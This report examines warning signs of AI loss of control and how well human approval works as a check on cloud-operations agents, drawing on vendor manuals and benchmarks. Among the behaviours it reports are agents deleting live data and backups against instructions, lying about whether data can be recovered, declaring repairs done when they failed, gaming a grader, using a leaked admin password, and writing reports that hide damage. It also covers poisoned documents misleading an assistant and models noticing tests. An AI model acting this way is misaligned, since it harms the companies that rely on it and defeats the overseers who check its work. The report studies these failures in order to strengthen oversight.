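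### Seven warning signs, all of them conduct

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to define the signs that should worry people before control is lost. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method from military intelligence. Analysts first list the indicators they should watch for and then record indications, which are documented cases of those things happening. The seven indicators are:

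| Indicator | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals covertly while appearing to follow its instructions |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains tools, permissions or data beyond its limits |
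| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment during use |

Six warning levels describe how far these have spread:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
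| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale |

The levels are hard to apply because the framework does not make clear how many of a level's conditions must be met. In one documented case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the user that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and harm, so it fits most of the description of Level 4, but it was a single incident that people quickly contained. Tkeshelashvili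 and colleagues take no position on the current level.

None of the seven indicators measures an AI's skill at running a cluster or at anything else. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose to leave skill out. The US military definition they quote covers an adversary's "intention or capability", but their own covers only behaviours. There are good reasons for this choice. Analysts can document a lie or an evaded shutdown as an event, but skill rises with almost every new model and is what customers pay for, so an indicator based on it would always be triggered.

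The framework misses the passive form of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do describe this form as a gradual surrender of decisions to AI, and compare it with the way Soviet citizens ceded control to a political system. But a company whose agents handled every incident honestly and well would stay at Level 0 even after its last engineer had forgotten how to take over.

Wider permissions can make warning signs disappear. An agent that creates machines beyond its limit is acquiring resources without authority, but if the company raises the limit, the same act is no longer a warning sign. Anyone who uses the seven indicators would also need to track measures such as the share of incidents that agents close alone and the date when the engineers last ran the service without agents.

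AI developers' safety frameworks do include a measure of skill, but it concerns research. In the 2025 versions that Stix and colleagues quote, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that AI had been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. Crossing either threshold is weak evidence of who can still operate the machines. A developer could automate much of its research while its engineers kept control of the clusters. Its engineers could also lose that control while its researchers still did most of the thinking.

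### The removal test

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, offers a way to measure dependence directly. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much output a sector would lose if its people disappeared, and separately how much it would lose if its machines did. In symbols, let Y be output with both, Y_AI the output of the AI systems alone and Y_P the output of the people alone. The two losses are

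loss without people: h = 1 − Y_AI ÷ Y

loss without AI: a = 1 − Y_P ÷ Y

Cotra then defines three milestones. At adequacy, h falls below 100%, so the machines can produce something by themselves, however badly. At parity, a becomes larger than h, so losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At supremacy, h falls below zero, so output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person teamed with a computer can only agree with it or make its play worse.

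The two losses do not have to add up to 100%, because people and machines can both be nearly indispensable. Without machines, farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields, but without farmers the tractors would stand still, so h is still 100%.

The difference matters for operating a cluster. Take a team that, with its agents, resolves 100 incidents a month, and suppose its situation changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

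| Stage | Resolved without agents | Resolved without engineers | a | h | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 0 | 10% | 100% | None |
| Middle | 50 | 40 | 50% | 60% | Adequacy |
| Late | 15 | 75 | 85% | 25% | Parity |

A human chokepoint works only if, among other things, the organisation can keep the service running without the agents, which depends on a. In the late stage, the engineers can still refuse a single repair, but if they stopped using the agents altogether, 85 incidents a month would go unresolved. Refusing anything large would therefore disrupt the service too much to be practical. The figure h measures how much the agents still need the company's engineers.

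Approval rules can hide a low h. If every repair needs a signature, output without people is zero, even if the signer has approved everything for a year without reading it. To find out whether the signer contributes anything, testers have to remove the rule as well and compare results under automatic and human approval.

The length of the test matters too, because Kubernetes' automatic repairs can hide both losses for a few days. Over several months, disks fill up, certificates expire and someone has to release new software. Companies could cheaply measure *a* by switching the agents off for a planned day, then a planned week, and counting the problems the engineers fail to resolve.

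Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, the whole chain of chip factories, power plants and mines behind the models. Writing in 2026, Cotra thought that research agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not have been shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because nobody hands over a research programme to systems that can barely keep it moving. In operations, by contrast, a company can hand over one type of alert at a time, so it may learn much sooner how well agents manage alone, and may also pass parity without deciding to.

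### Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with Cotra about production. In their Asterisk debate, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it below 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts mostly concern the physical world. Robots can dance, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard, and no robot hand matches a human one. A robot also has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, while a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, Lee had seen sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and expected them to spread everywhere, but they did not. Self-driving cars handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, and the remaining cases took far longer than anyone could predict. Lee expects companies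 to automate 95–99% of a job and hire people for the rest, who will have to be where the work is, for example at a particular mine in Chile.

Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that companies have strong reasons to automate chip production. Cotra also guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement matters less for chokepoints than it seems to, because even on Lee's sceptical view, people could still be doing the physical work long after an AI had taken over the decisions. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society's high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them, and thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots replace those people. Lee doubts that people would put up with it, and thinks it would take tens of millions of them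 rather than Cotra's thousands. The number matters because, as Cotra points out, if an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, coerced or willing, that could be enough for a takeover. Tens of millions would be much harder to control.

One of Lee's objections applies to clusters. If every worker in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks others might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Operations teams have the same kind of knowledge, such as which alerts they can safely ignore, but vendors are now building agents that collect it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one called AWS DevOps Agent. According to *Document history*, AWS's change log for the product's manual, the agent now stores information about how a customer's code and release systems fit together,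 and learns from engineers' corrections after failed investigations. These notes could help engineers keep up their own skills if they read them too, but if only the agent reads them, the company's knowledge of its own system moves into the product.

### What commercial agents may do without approval

Vendors' manuals show how much of this work companies can already delegate, but not how much they actually delegate.

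Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings for Azure SRE Agent, a product that works on systems in the company's cloud. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a change such as restarting a slow application, and shows an administrator Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

A new agent starts in Review mode. But customers also write response plans for incidents and schedule regular tasks, and each of these has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous and overrides the agent-wide one. A team could therefore create an agent, see that it is in Review mode, add a response plan without changing the options, and end up with an agent that repairs incidents without asking. On the same page, Microsoft advises using Autonomous for test systems, health checks and cost reports, but Review for production incidents and security alerts,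 so the default contradicts its advice where a mistake would do the most damage.

Review mode also covers less than its name suggests. It holds changes to Azure infrastructure for approval, but the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds further rules. Read-only commands run immediately. Microsoft says elsewhere in the manual that the agent never executes delete commands in either mode. Otherwise, only the permissions of the agent's own account limit it. The changes it can make include assigning roles, which gives an account new permissions, but only if the agent's account has the right to grant them.

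Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels that customers can choose between. A Reader agent can only view systems, while a Privileged agent can operate them. When a Reader needs to act, it asks a person for temporary access. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly capable AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting permissions, and an outage is about the best time to do that if the agent seems to know the answer. Asking for approval can work well when the administrator understands the request, because the access ends afterwards.

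AWS started from a more cautious position. In a page on limiting the agent's access, AWS advises customers to grant only read-only permissions. On Kubernetes clusters the agent gets a policy that lets it view but not change anything, as AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* explains. Then AWS widened its reach in steps:

- The public preview ended on 30 March 2026, the date given in AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability*.
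- On 23 June AWS created a set of permissions for changes that an operator has approved, listed as AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026).
- On 25 August AWS documented "directed actions", in which an operator asks the agent to change something.
- On 20 November it extended its guidance on these actions to outside services such as GitHub, where companies keep their code, and PagerDuty, which alerts engineers on call.
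- On 2 December it documented mitigation plans, which the agent carries out one stage at a time, with options to stop or roll back.

In Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an engineer who tested the August version found that every change needed the operator's approval each time. For each run, the agent received only the permissions for the operations the operator had approved, even if its role allowed more. This design is good for a reviewer, who judges one small step and knows that the agent cannot take another without approval.

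Customers can build a way around the human chokepoint, and AWS shows them how to pass a finished mitigation plan to a coding agent that runs unattended, edits the code and pushes the changes to the company's repository. A person then checks the repair only if the repository's rules require it.

### How a record of approvals can mislead

Microsoft recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the types of incident where the team always approves them. This is sensible because it lets a team delegate one kind of repair at a time, based on evidence from its own systems, which no benchmark can provide.

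But a few weeks of approvals are weak evidence that an agent's repairs are reliable. If a type of incident occurs once a week, four weeks produce four approvals. An agent whose repair is wrong one time in five has a 41% chance of making four good repairs in a row (0.8⁴) and an 11% chance of making ten. Rare incidents, which are often the serious ones, would require a much longer trial.

The record also depends on the reviewer, and a reviewer who has stopped reading approves everything. A nominal chokepoint therefore produces the kind of record that Microsoft suggests as a reason to remove it. A team could guard against this by checking a sample of approved repairs some days later, or by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is wrong and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

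Researchers have found that reviewers get careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An engineer reviewing a repair at three in the morning is in a similar position, because approving it takes one click, while refusing it means diagnosing the incident oneself. But labelling data is a low-stakes task, and engineers who will have to deal with a failed repair have more reason to be careful.

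In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical failure of human approval on an electricity grid. An attacker has tampered with the documents that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. The operator has full authority throughout but is tired, short of time and missing information, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Thapa and colleagues recommend combining human approval with narrow permissions and a way to undo every change, so that safety does not depend on approval alone.

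A product's design can make judgement easier or harder. Since November, AWS's agent has been able to show a preliminary root cause before the full investigation finishes. This could save time, but agents in SREGym tended to settle on the first plausible cause, and a tired engineer who sees an early guess may do the same. AWS also lets customers request a quality review of a finished investigation, or have reviews run automatically on a sample. These reviews would be more useful to a supervisor than the early guess because they arrive when there is time to read them.

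### Whether delegation has followed the scores

Between June and December 2026, AWS gave its agent the power to make changes, while the best agents went from failing many single incidents to repairing every fault on SREGym-Lite. This is consistent with companies delegating according to skill, but AWS's list of changes doesn't include reasons. Vendors often release a read-only product before one that can also act, so the order would probably have been the same if scores had not risen.

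In a 2025 version of the manual for its agent, Microsoft told users that "any agent action taken on your behalf requires your approval". That October it opened the agent to everyone as a public preview (Jain, 2025). Response plans now run without approval unless the customer changes the setting. Yet the best model on Incident-Arena still failed about four runs in ten, and the agents on SRE-Marathon repaired almost nothing. The default therefore gives the agent more autonomy than these scores justify for difficult incidents, though probably not for restarting a slow application in a test system. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many customers use the default for each kind of task.

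Some companies have taken back control after a failure, as OpenAI did in July. Business Insider reported in March 2026 that Amazon had tightened its controls on code changes after outages. A low benchmark score would have been a less damaging warning, but these benchmarks hardly test for the kind of conduct that led OpenAI to act.

Greater skill in one area can also be a reason to delegate less in another, as when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in August because of its possible hacking abilities. The skills that make an agent excellent at repairing clusters also help it break them, but a company that looks only at its repair score would see a reason to widen its permissions.

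In Azure SRE Agent, an administrator can easily restore human approval by switching a response plan back to Review in the settings. But the engineers who then get the Approve button may not have handled that type of incident for a year. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If engineers' skills fade in a similar way, they will be worse at reviewing the agent's actions than they were before the company let it act without approval.

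## What a benchmark score says about the human role

A benchmark can't show that an engineer has lost the skill to review an agent's work, because it tests only the agent. The scores alone also can't establish that the engineers' role is safe when agents fail most of the tests, or finished when agents pass them all, though people draw both conclusions.

Unless the test drew out everything the agent can do, a low score doesn't show that people are needed, because a company may get better results than the testers did, for example by allowing more time or using better software around the same model. A high score shows that agents could do the work. The human role then depends on which systems and permissions the company hands over, and on whether its engineers can still refuse a change, judge it and run the service themselves. Two companies could buy the same agent, with a perfect score, and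 one could keep a working chokepoint while the other ended up with one in name only.

### Why a score can be too low

Time and step limits hold scores down. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent an hour, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol ran out of time or steps in a quarter to a third of their failures. The agents had no clock they could check, and Fu and colleagues want to give them one. But only eight of the 325 runs that ended without a declaration had repaired the system, so extra time might not have helped much.

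Refusals have a similar effect. AI companies train or filter their models to decline hacking requests, and some ordinary repair work resembles hacking. Fu and colleagues repeated a refused run up to three times before counting it as a failure. This is the right way to count for a customer whose agent has the same safeguards, but it understates what the model could do without them.

Weak harnesses hide ability too, as STRATUS showed when it did far worse on AIOpsLab without retries.

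Most benchmarks also score one agent at a time, while a company can use several. On Incident-Arena, the two best models have different weaknesses. In one task, message sending slows severely and then storage slows as well. GPT-6 Astra failed it in all 15 runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. In another task, Astra passed 14 of 15 and Opus 5.5 only four. If a company could send each task to the model that did best on it, the average pass rate would be 78%, compared with 59% for Astra alone. That estimate is too high, because the best model for each task is identified from the same results, with only 12 to 18 runs per model and task. Still, one agent's repeated failure at a task doesn't show that the task needs a person.

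### Why a score can be too high

If a fault and its solution are in a model's training data, the model may remember the answer. To limit this, Fu and colleagues built one of their three applications from scratch, planted new faults in the two public ones, and blocked the agents from websites that host source code. Many other operations benchmarks reuse the same few demo shop applications, whose code has been public for years.

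A lenient verifier inflates a score even if nothing has leaked. Without its safety checks, Incident-Arena would have passed 71% of runs instead of 38%. Fu and colleagues also cite problems in tests of ordinary programming. On SWE-bench, 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the software developers' own tests. On SWE-Marathon, which tests very long programming tasks, agents got around the verifier in 10.2% of runs.

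An agent can also attack the verifier. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it instead of doing the task. Fu and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, which left out the criteria for submitting an answer. They fixed the task, but an agent could pass a less carefully checked benchmark this way without repairing anything.

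Finally, models may recognise that they are in a test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro told tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83. Given one random test and one random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To make their tasks less obvious, Fu and colleagues wrote the instructions without formatting or phrases typical of AI text. It is hard to tell whether recognition would raise or lower a score, because an agent might take more care during a test than at work, or it might hold back to look less capable.

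### Failures that look like successes

A pass rate lumps together failures that a supervisor would experience very differently. By Fu and colleagues' count of failures, out of every 100 attempts on Incident-Arena:

- 35 repaired the fault
- 54 ended with the agent declaring the incident over although the repair failed the checks
- 11 ran out of time or steps without a declaration

The paper's other tally gives 38 successes, which would leave about 51 false declarations.

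In the 11 unfinished attempts, the supervisor at least knows that the incident is still open. The other 54 failures are silent because the agent tells the supervisor only that the work is done. Of the 89 declarations that the work is done, 35 (39%) are true. The supervisor should have put the chance of a good repair at 35% before hearing from the agent, so the declaration adds almost no information.

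A supervisor who watched the traffic for three minutes, as Fu and colleagues' verifier did, would catch some of these failures. In about 33 of every 100 runs, the service met its targets but the agent had broken a safety rule or left a repair that wouldn't last. So at least about 20 of the 54 silent failures left a service that was still slow or failing under traffic, which the supervisor would see. The others would look fine until the next restart, or until someone noticed what else the agent had changed.

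Ranking agents by silent failures gives a different order from ranking them by pass rate. For each of five models, the table shows how 100 attempts would split, given the model's pass rate and the share of its failures that ended without a declaration.

| Model | Repaired | Silent failure | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 53 | 3 |
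| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 59 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26 | 47 | 27 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by five points in repairs and twelve in silent failures. Muse Spark has the fewest repairs. It has fewer silent failures than Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but mostly because its provider's limits kept cutting it off.

A supervisor might reasonably prefer an agent with a lower pass rate. Suppose agent A repairs 80 incidents out of 100 and silently fails on the other 20. Agent B repairs 60, hands over 39 and silently fails on one. If a handover costs the engineers h hours and a silent failure costs them s hours, A costs 20s and B costs 39h + s. B is cheaper whenever

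s > (39 ÷ 19) × h

So although A would be 20 points ahead on a leaderboard, B is the better agent to work with if a silent failure is a little more than twice as bad as a handover. That seems likely, since someone has to discover the silent failure, undo the damage and still do the repair.

### Ten repairs in a row

A company that stops checking an agent's repairs needs all of them to be good. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, it gets ten in a row right with probability p¹⁰. That is 1.2% for an agent with a success rate of 64.3%, the best score in Fu and colleagues' summary, and 90% for one with a success rate of 99%. An agent needs a success rate of about 93% to have an even chance of making ten good repairs in a row.

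GPT-6 Astra passes some Incident-Arena tasks almost every time and others never, so its attempts are not fully independent. At its overall pass rate of 59%, Astra would have a 0.5% chance of resolving ten different incidents drawn at random from a pool like Incident-Arena's. If one of the 20 tasks were chosen at random and repeated ten times, its average chance of ten successes would be roughly 24%. A company would therefore learn more from the results for each kind of incident than from an overall pass rate.

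A post in Gary Marcus's newsletter makes the point about checking in plain terms. According to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a 50% success rate is very useful if a person reviews each result and discards the bad ones, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer, where the necessary rate is between 95% and 99.9%. A simple formula shows how much the reviewer contributes. If a reviewer catches a share c of the agent's bad repairs and gets them fixed, the combined success rate is

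p + (1 − p) × c

If the agent's success rate p is 64.3% and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad repairs, the chance of a good outcome is 96.4%, and the chance of ten in a row rises from about 1% to 70%. An agent with a 90% success rate and no reviewer would get ten in a row only 35% of the time. The reviewer's catch rate can therefore matter more than a large gain in the agent's score, and none of these benchmarks measures it.

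Showing that an agent has reached 99% would also take far more testing than anyone does now. An agent would have to pass about 300 independent tests without a failure before a tester could say with 95% confidence that its true success rate was at least 99%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on SREGym-Lite covers 17 faults. If those were a random sample of similar faults, the true success rate could still be as low as 84%, and the chance of ten successes in a row as low as 17%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report results at 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the answer.

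### How people do on the same tests

Few operations benchmarks have tested any engineers, so it is usually unclear whether they unfairly hold agents to a standard that engineers don't meet. Incident-Arena, for example, has no human baseline.

DBA-Bench, published by Chen, Jiang and colleagues in July 2026, does have a human baseline. It tests repairs of 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases and penalizes unsafe actions. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios (99), and the best automated system 17.9% (19). That gap is far too wide to be luck, even with only one run per scenario. At that time, a company that took its administrators off this kind of work would have lost most of its safe repairs.

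The comparison may already be out of date, because the benchmark appeared too early to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The human score is still useful even if agents have improved. An administrator with a 93.4% success rate has only about a 50% chance of getting ten independent repairs in a row right. A company that accepts this error rate from its administrators has no reason to demand 99% from an agent, as long as the agent's failures are no more harmful and no harder to notice.

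*DiagDBench* (2026) shows what an experienced administrator might see in a newer agent's work. GPT-6 Astra had to speed up a PostgreSQL database of films, where a transaction left open too long and a steady load of background updates were blocking other work. After ten rounds of looking for locks, ending sessions and refreshing the database's statistics, performance had improved only modestly. A human administrator's remarks list three faults in the approach:

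- Ending active sessions can interrupt work that someone needs, so an administrator would arrange it with the people running that work.
- The agent kept removing connections that came straight back, when it should have traced the updates to whoever was submitting them and slowed them down.
- When the database stayed slow, an administrator would have checked its settings and the other demands on the machine.

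This is one case and one set of remarks, but most benchmarks can't reward the behaviour in the first remark, because nobody owns the simulated workload and the agent has nobody to ask.

For diagnosis, the best human comparison comes from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs from 63 real incidents at the company. Some ask whether a graph shows anything abnormal, others ask when the abnormality began, and the hardest ask whether two graphs became abnormal together and which did so first. Two Datadog researchers who specialise in monitoring answered a quarter of the questions and got 72.7% right. Two colleagues without that background got 69.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62.7% on the full set, the best of the general models tested, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.4. A program that always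 picked the most common answer to each type of question would score 45.1%.

The gap between GPT-5 and the experts is smaller than it looks because the model answered more questions than they did. On the 188 questions that the people also answered, GPT-5 scored 69% (58 wrong), about the same as the non-specialists. Differences of a few points mean little because the study included only four people.

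People and models tended to make different mistakes. At least one specialist correctly answered 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 got wrong, and GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 that both specialists missed. The people misread fine details or instructions, perhaps because the task was tedious, while the models lacked knowledge of the systems or contradicted themselves. Xie and colleagues calculate that a specialist paired with a model would score 87.2% if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either of them had it.

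No company has a perfect judge, so 87.2% is a ceiling. That figure also depends on the specialist answering independently. An engineer who reads the agent's diagnosis first may just agree with it, which would lose the benefit of the two making different mistakes. A company could avoid this by asking the engineer for a quick opinion before showing them the agent's diagnosis.

### Time horizons and operations scores

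AI looks more capable in METR's measurements than in most operations benchmarks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

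The best models fail about four in ten runs on Incident-Arena, where each job has to be finished in an hour. That failure rate is surprisingly high for a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks. Several differences between the two measurements could explain it.

Nobody has measured how long people need for Incident-Arena's tasks. The one-hour limit applies to the agent, and some tasks might take an engineer a day.

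The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Routine repairs take minutes and serious outages take hours, so a rising time horizon could mean rapid progress on one and little change on the other.

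The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January 2026 task set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also held for the November figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

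The most important difference is probably what counts as success. METR found in follow-up work that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Incident-Arena's safety checks similarly lower its pass rate.

Figures from inside AI companies are also much lower than METR's. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, which suggests a horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

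Naam's comparison is rough. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from the models' scores on other tests, and some real requests are ones nobody could fulfil, which lowers the internal figures. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole factor of 33. Operations work at a company is more like those internal requests than METR's tasks, because the instructions are short and often nothing checks the result automatically. Agents on call will probably do worse than their time horizons suggest, though better each year.

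METR's update also covers work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing an MIT Technology Review article, that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether to make a risky repair at a busy time also takes judgement, so these findings give some support for keeping a person in that role. The support is indirect, because scoring philosophical arguments is very different from administering databases.

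### Which measurements bear on a working chokepoint

Pass rates don't directly measure any of the three conditions for a working chokepoint (refusal, judgement and carrying on without the agents), but a few other results are relevant to them.

The most useful experiment on refusal used databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested agents on routine tasks with hidden hazards across nine database systems, with an administrator's password planted in a table the agents could read. Agents with restricted permissions used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused something they tried to do. The rate is low because the agents seldom saw the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

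The agents never found the password in a task designed to tempt them to use it. Instead, they tried to guess administrators' accounts in 127 of 288 trials, and the database rejected every attempt. So the technical refusal held unless the agents could easily find a way around it. The models were small ones that anyone can download. A stronger model might search harder for a way around a refusal, or might be more willing to accept it.

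Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker form of refusal than denying it access. Kaya and colleagues describe three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a company's live data against its instructions. In one, at DataTalks.Club, the agent was working on a migration and also deleted the automatic backups. The data was restored a day later from a copy held by the cloud provider's support staff. In all three cases, the data survived because the agent could not reach every copy.

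On judgement, Kaya and colleagues compared what the agents reported with what they had done. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable report, usually because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents wrote missed the damage or denied it. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary would miss these cases, so the database's command log would be a safer source. Other results also bear on judgement, such as how often agents on Cloud-OpsBench give complete evidence for a diagnosis, or how often a working repair on SREGym follows a wrong explanation.

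A company short of reviewers might ask another AI to do the judging. Fu and colleagues tried something similar by having four models read the records of Incident-Arena runs and look for attempts to cheat the checks. On the 2,272 runs that all four scored, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68% as suspicious or worse, and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15%. The two put a run in the same category only 44% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to score 696 of the 3,000 runs. The judges agreed more closely on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness, so a model could help the company decide which runs a person reads first, but not work out how many are bad.

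The best measure of whether people could carry on without the agents would be the removal test, which is the output lost when the agents are switched off. DBA-Bench shows that skilled administrators can still do one part of the work alone, but it did not test a company's own engineers after a year of approving an agent's repairs.

An engineer who takes over from an agent after a bad deletion needs backups more than diagnostic skill. Kaya and colleagues scripted 22 standard mistakes on four database systems and then tried to recover the data. With the minimum backups that the vendors recommend, they undid every loss of protected records. In trials with live agents and no such backups, permanent loss ranged from none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a copy before deleting a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. MySQL would probably have done better in real use, because the test setup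 erased its record of earlier changes.

### What a direct measure would record

Three measurements would say more about the human role than another pass rate.

The simplest is how often an agent hands over the incidents it can't resolve. Among an agent's failures, the escalation rate is

failures handed over ÷ (failures handed over + failures declared as repaired)

On Incident-Arena this rate is 317 ÷ (317 + 1,631), or 16%. Even 16% makes the agents look better than they were, because they ran out of time or steps rather than choosing to hand over. Fu and colleagues came closer to testing whether an agent will hand over with the modified task in which an outside process kept restoring the fault. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the incident, and it correctly said no in 6 of 17 runs (35%). That result comes from one agent on one impossible task.

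A proper test would give agents a way to call for a person and include some faults that nobody could fix with the permissions provided. It would also count unnecessary calls, because an agent that always calls for help would have a perfect escalation rate. It should include healthy systems too, as ORCA-bench, another 2026 benchmark, does in 195 of its 1,079 recorded tasks. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model tested on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. But ORCA-bench tests only diagnosis, so its agents have no repair to hand over to a person.

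The second measurement is the reviewers' catch rate, c in the formula above. Testers would mix bad changes into the agent's real requests and record how many bad and good changes the reviewers refused and how long each decision took. The system would have to block the planted changes even if a reviewer approved them, so that mistakes did no harm. The planted changes would also have to be rare, or the reviewers would be more alert than usual.

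Planted changes are rare, so the test takes a long time. At one per week, 20 planted changes would take almost five months, and a team that caught 18 of them could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Nobody appears to have published such a test for cloud operations. Researchers have measured how well people correct an AI's mistakes when labelling data, and ARFBench compares people's readings of graphs with a model's, but neither involves an engineer approving or refusing a change to a running system.

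The third is the time engineers need to restore service with the agents switched off. A team could plant a known fault in a copy of its system and measure the time until users' requests succeed again. The test would need to include engineers from the normal rota rather than the most experienced ones, and at least one fault that the agents usually handle, since engineers are most likely to lose the skills for fixing those faults. The engineers should also work without any notes that only the agents can read.

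There seem to be no published results of this kind either, at least for teams that already rely on agents. But many companies have a baseline in their records of outages from before they used agents. OpenAI's engineers took about four and a half hours to bring every cluster back in December 2024, and Google's took about five and a half to clear the corrupt image. Single outages differ too much to compare fairly, but a few years of them would give a typical recovery time. If drills without the agents now took three times as long, the company would know that its chokepoint was weakening, even if an engineer still signed off on every change and the agent's benchmark score hadn't changed.
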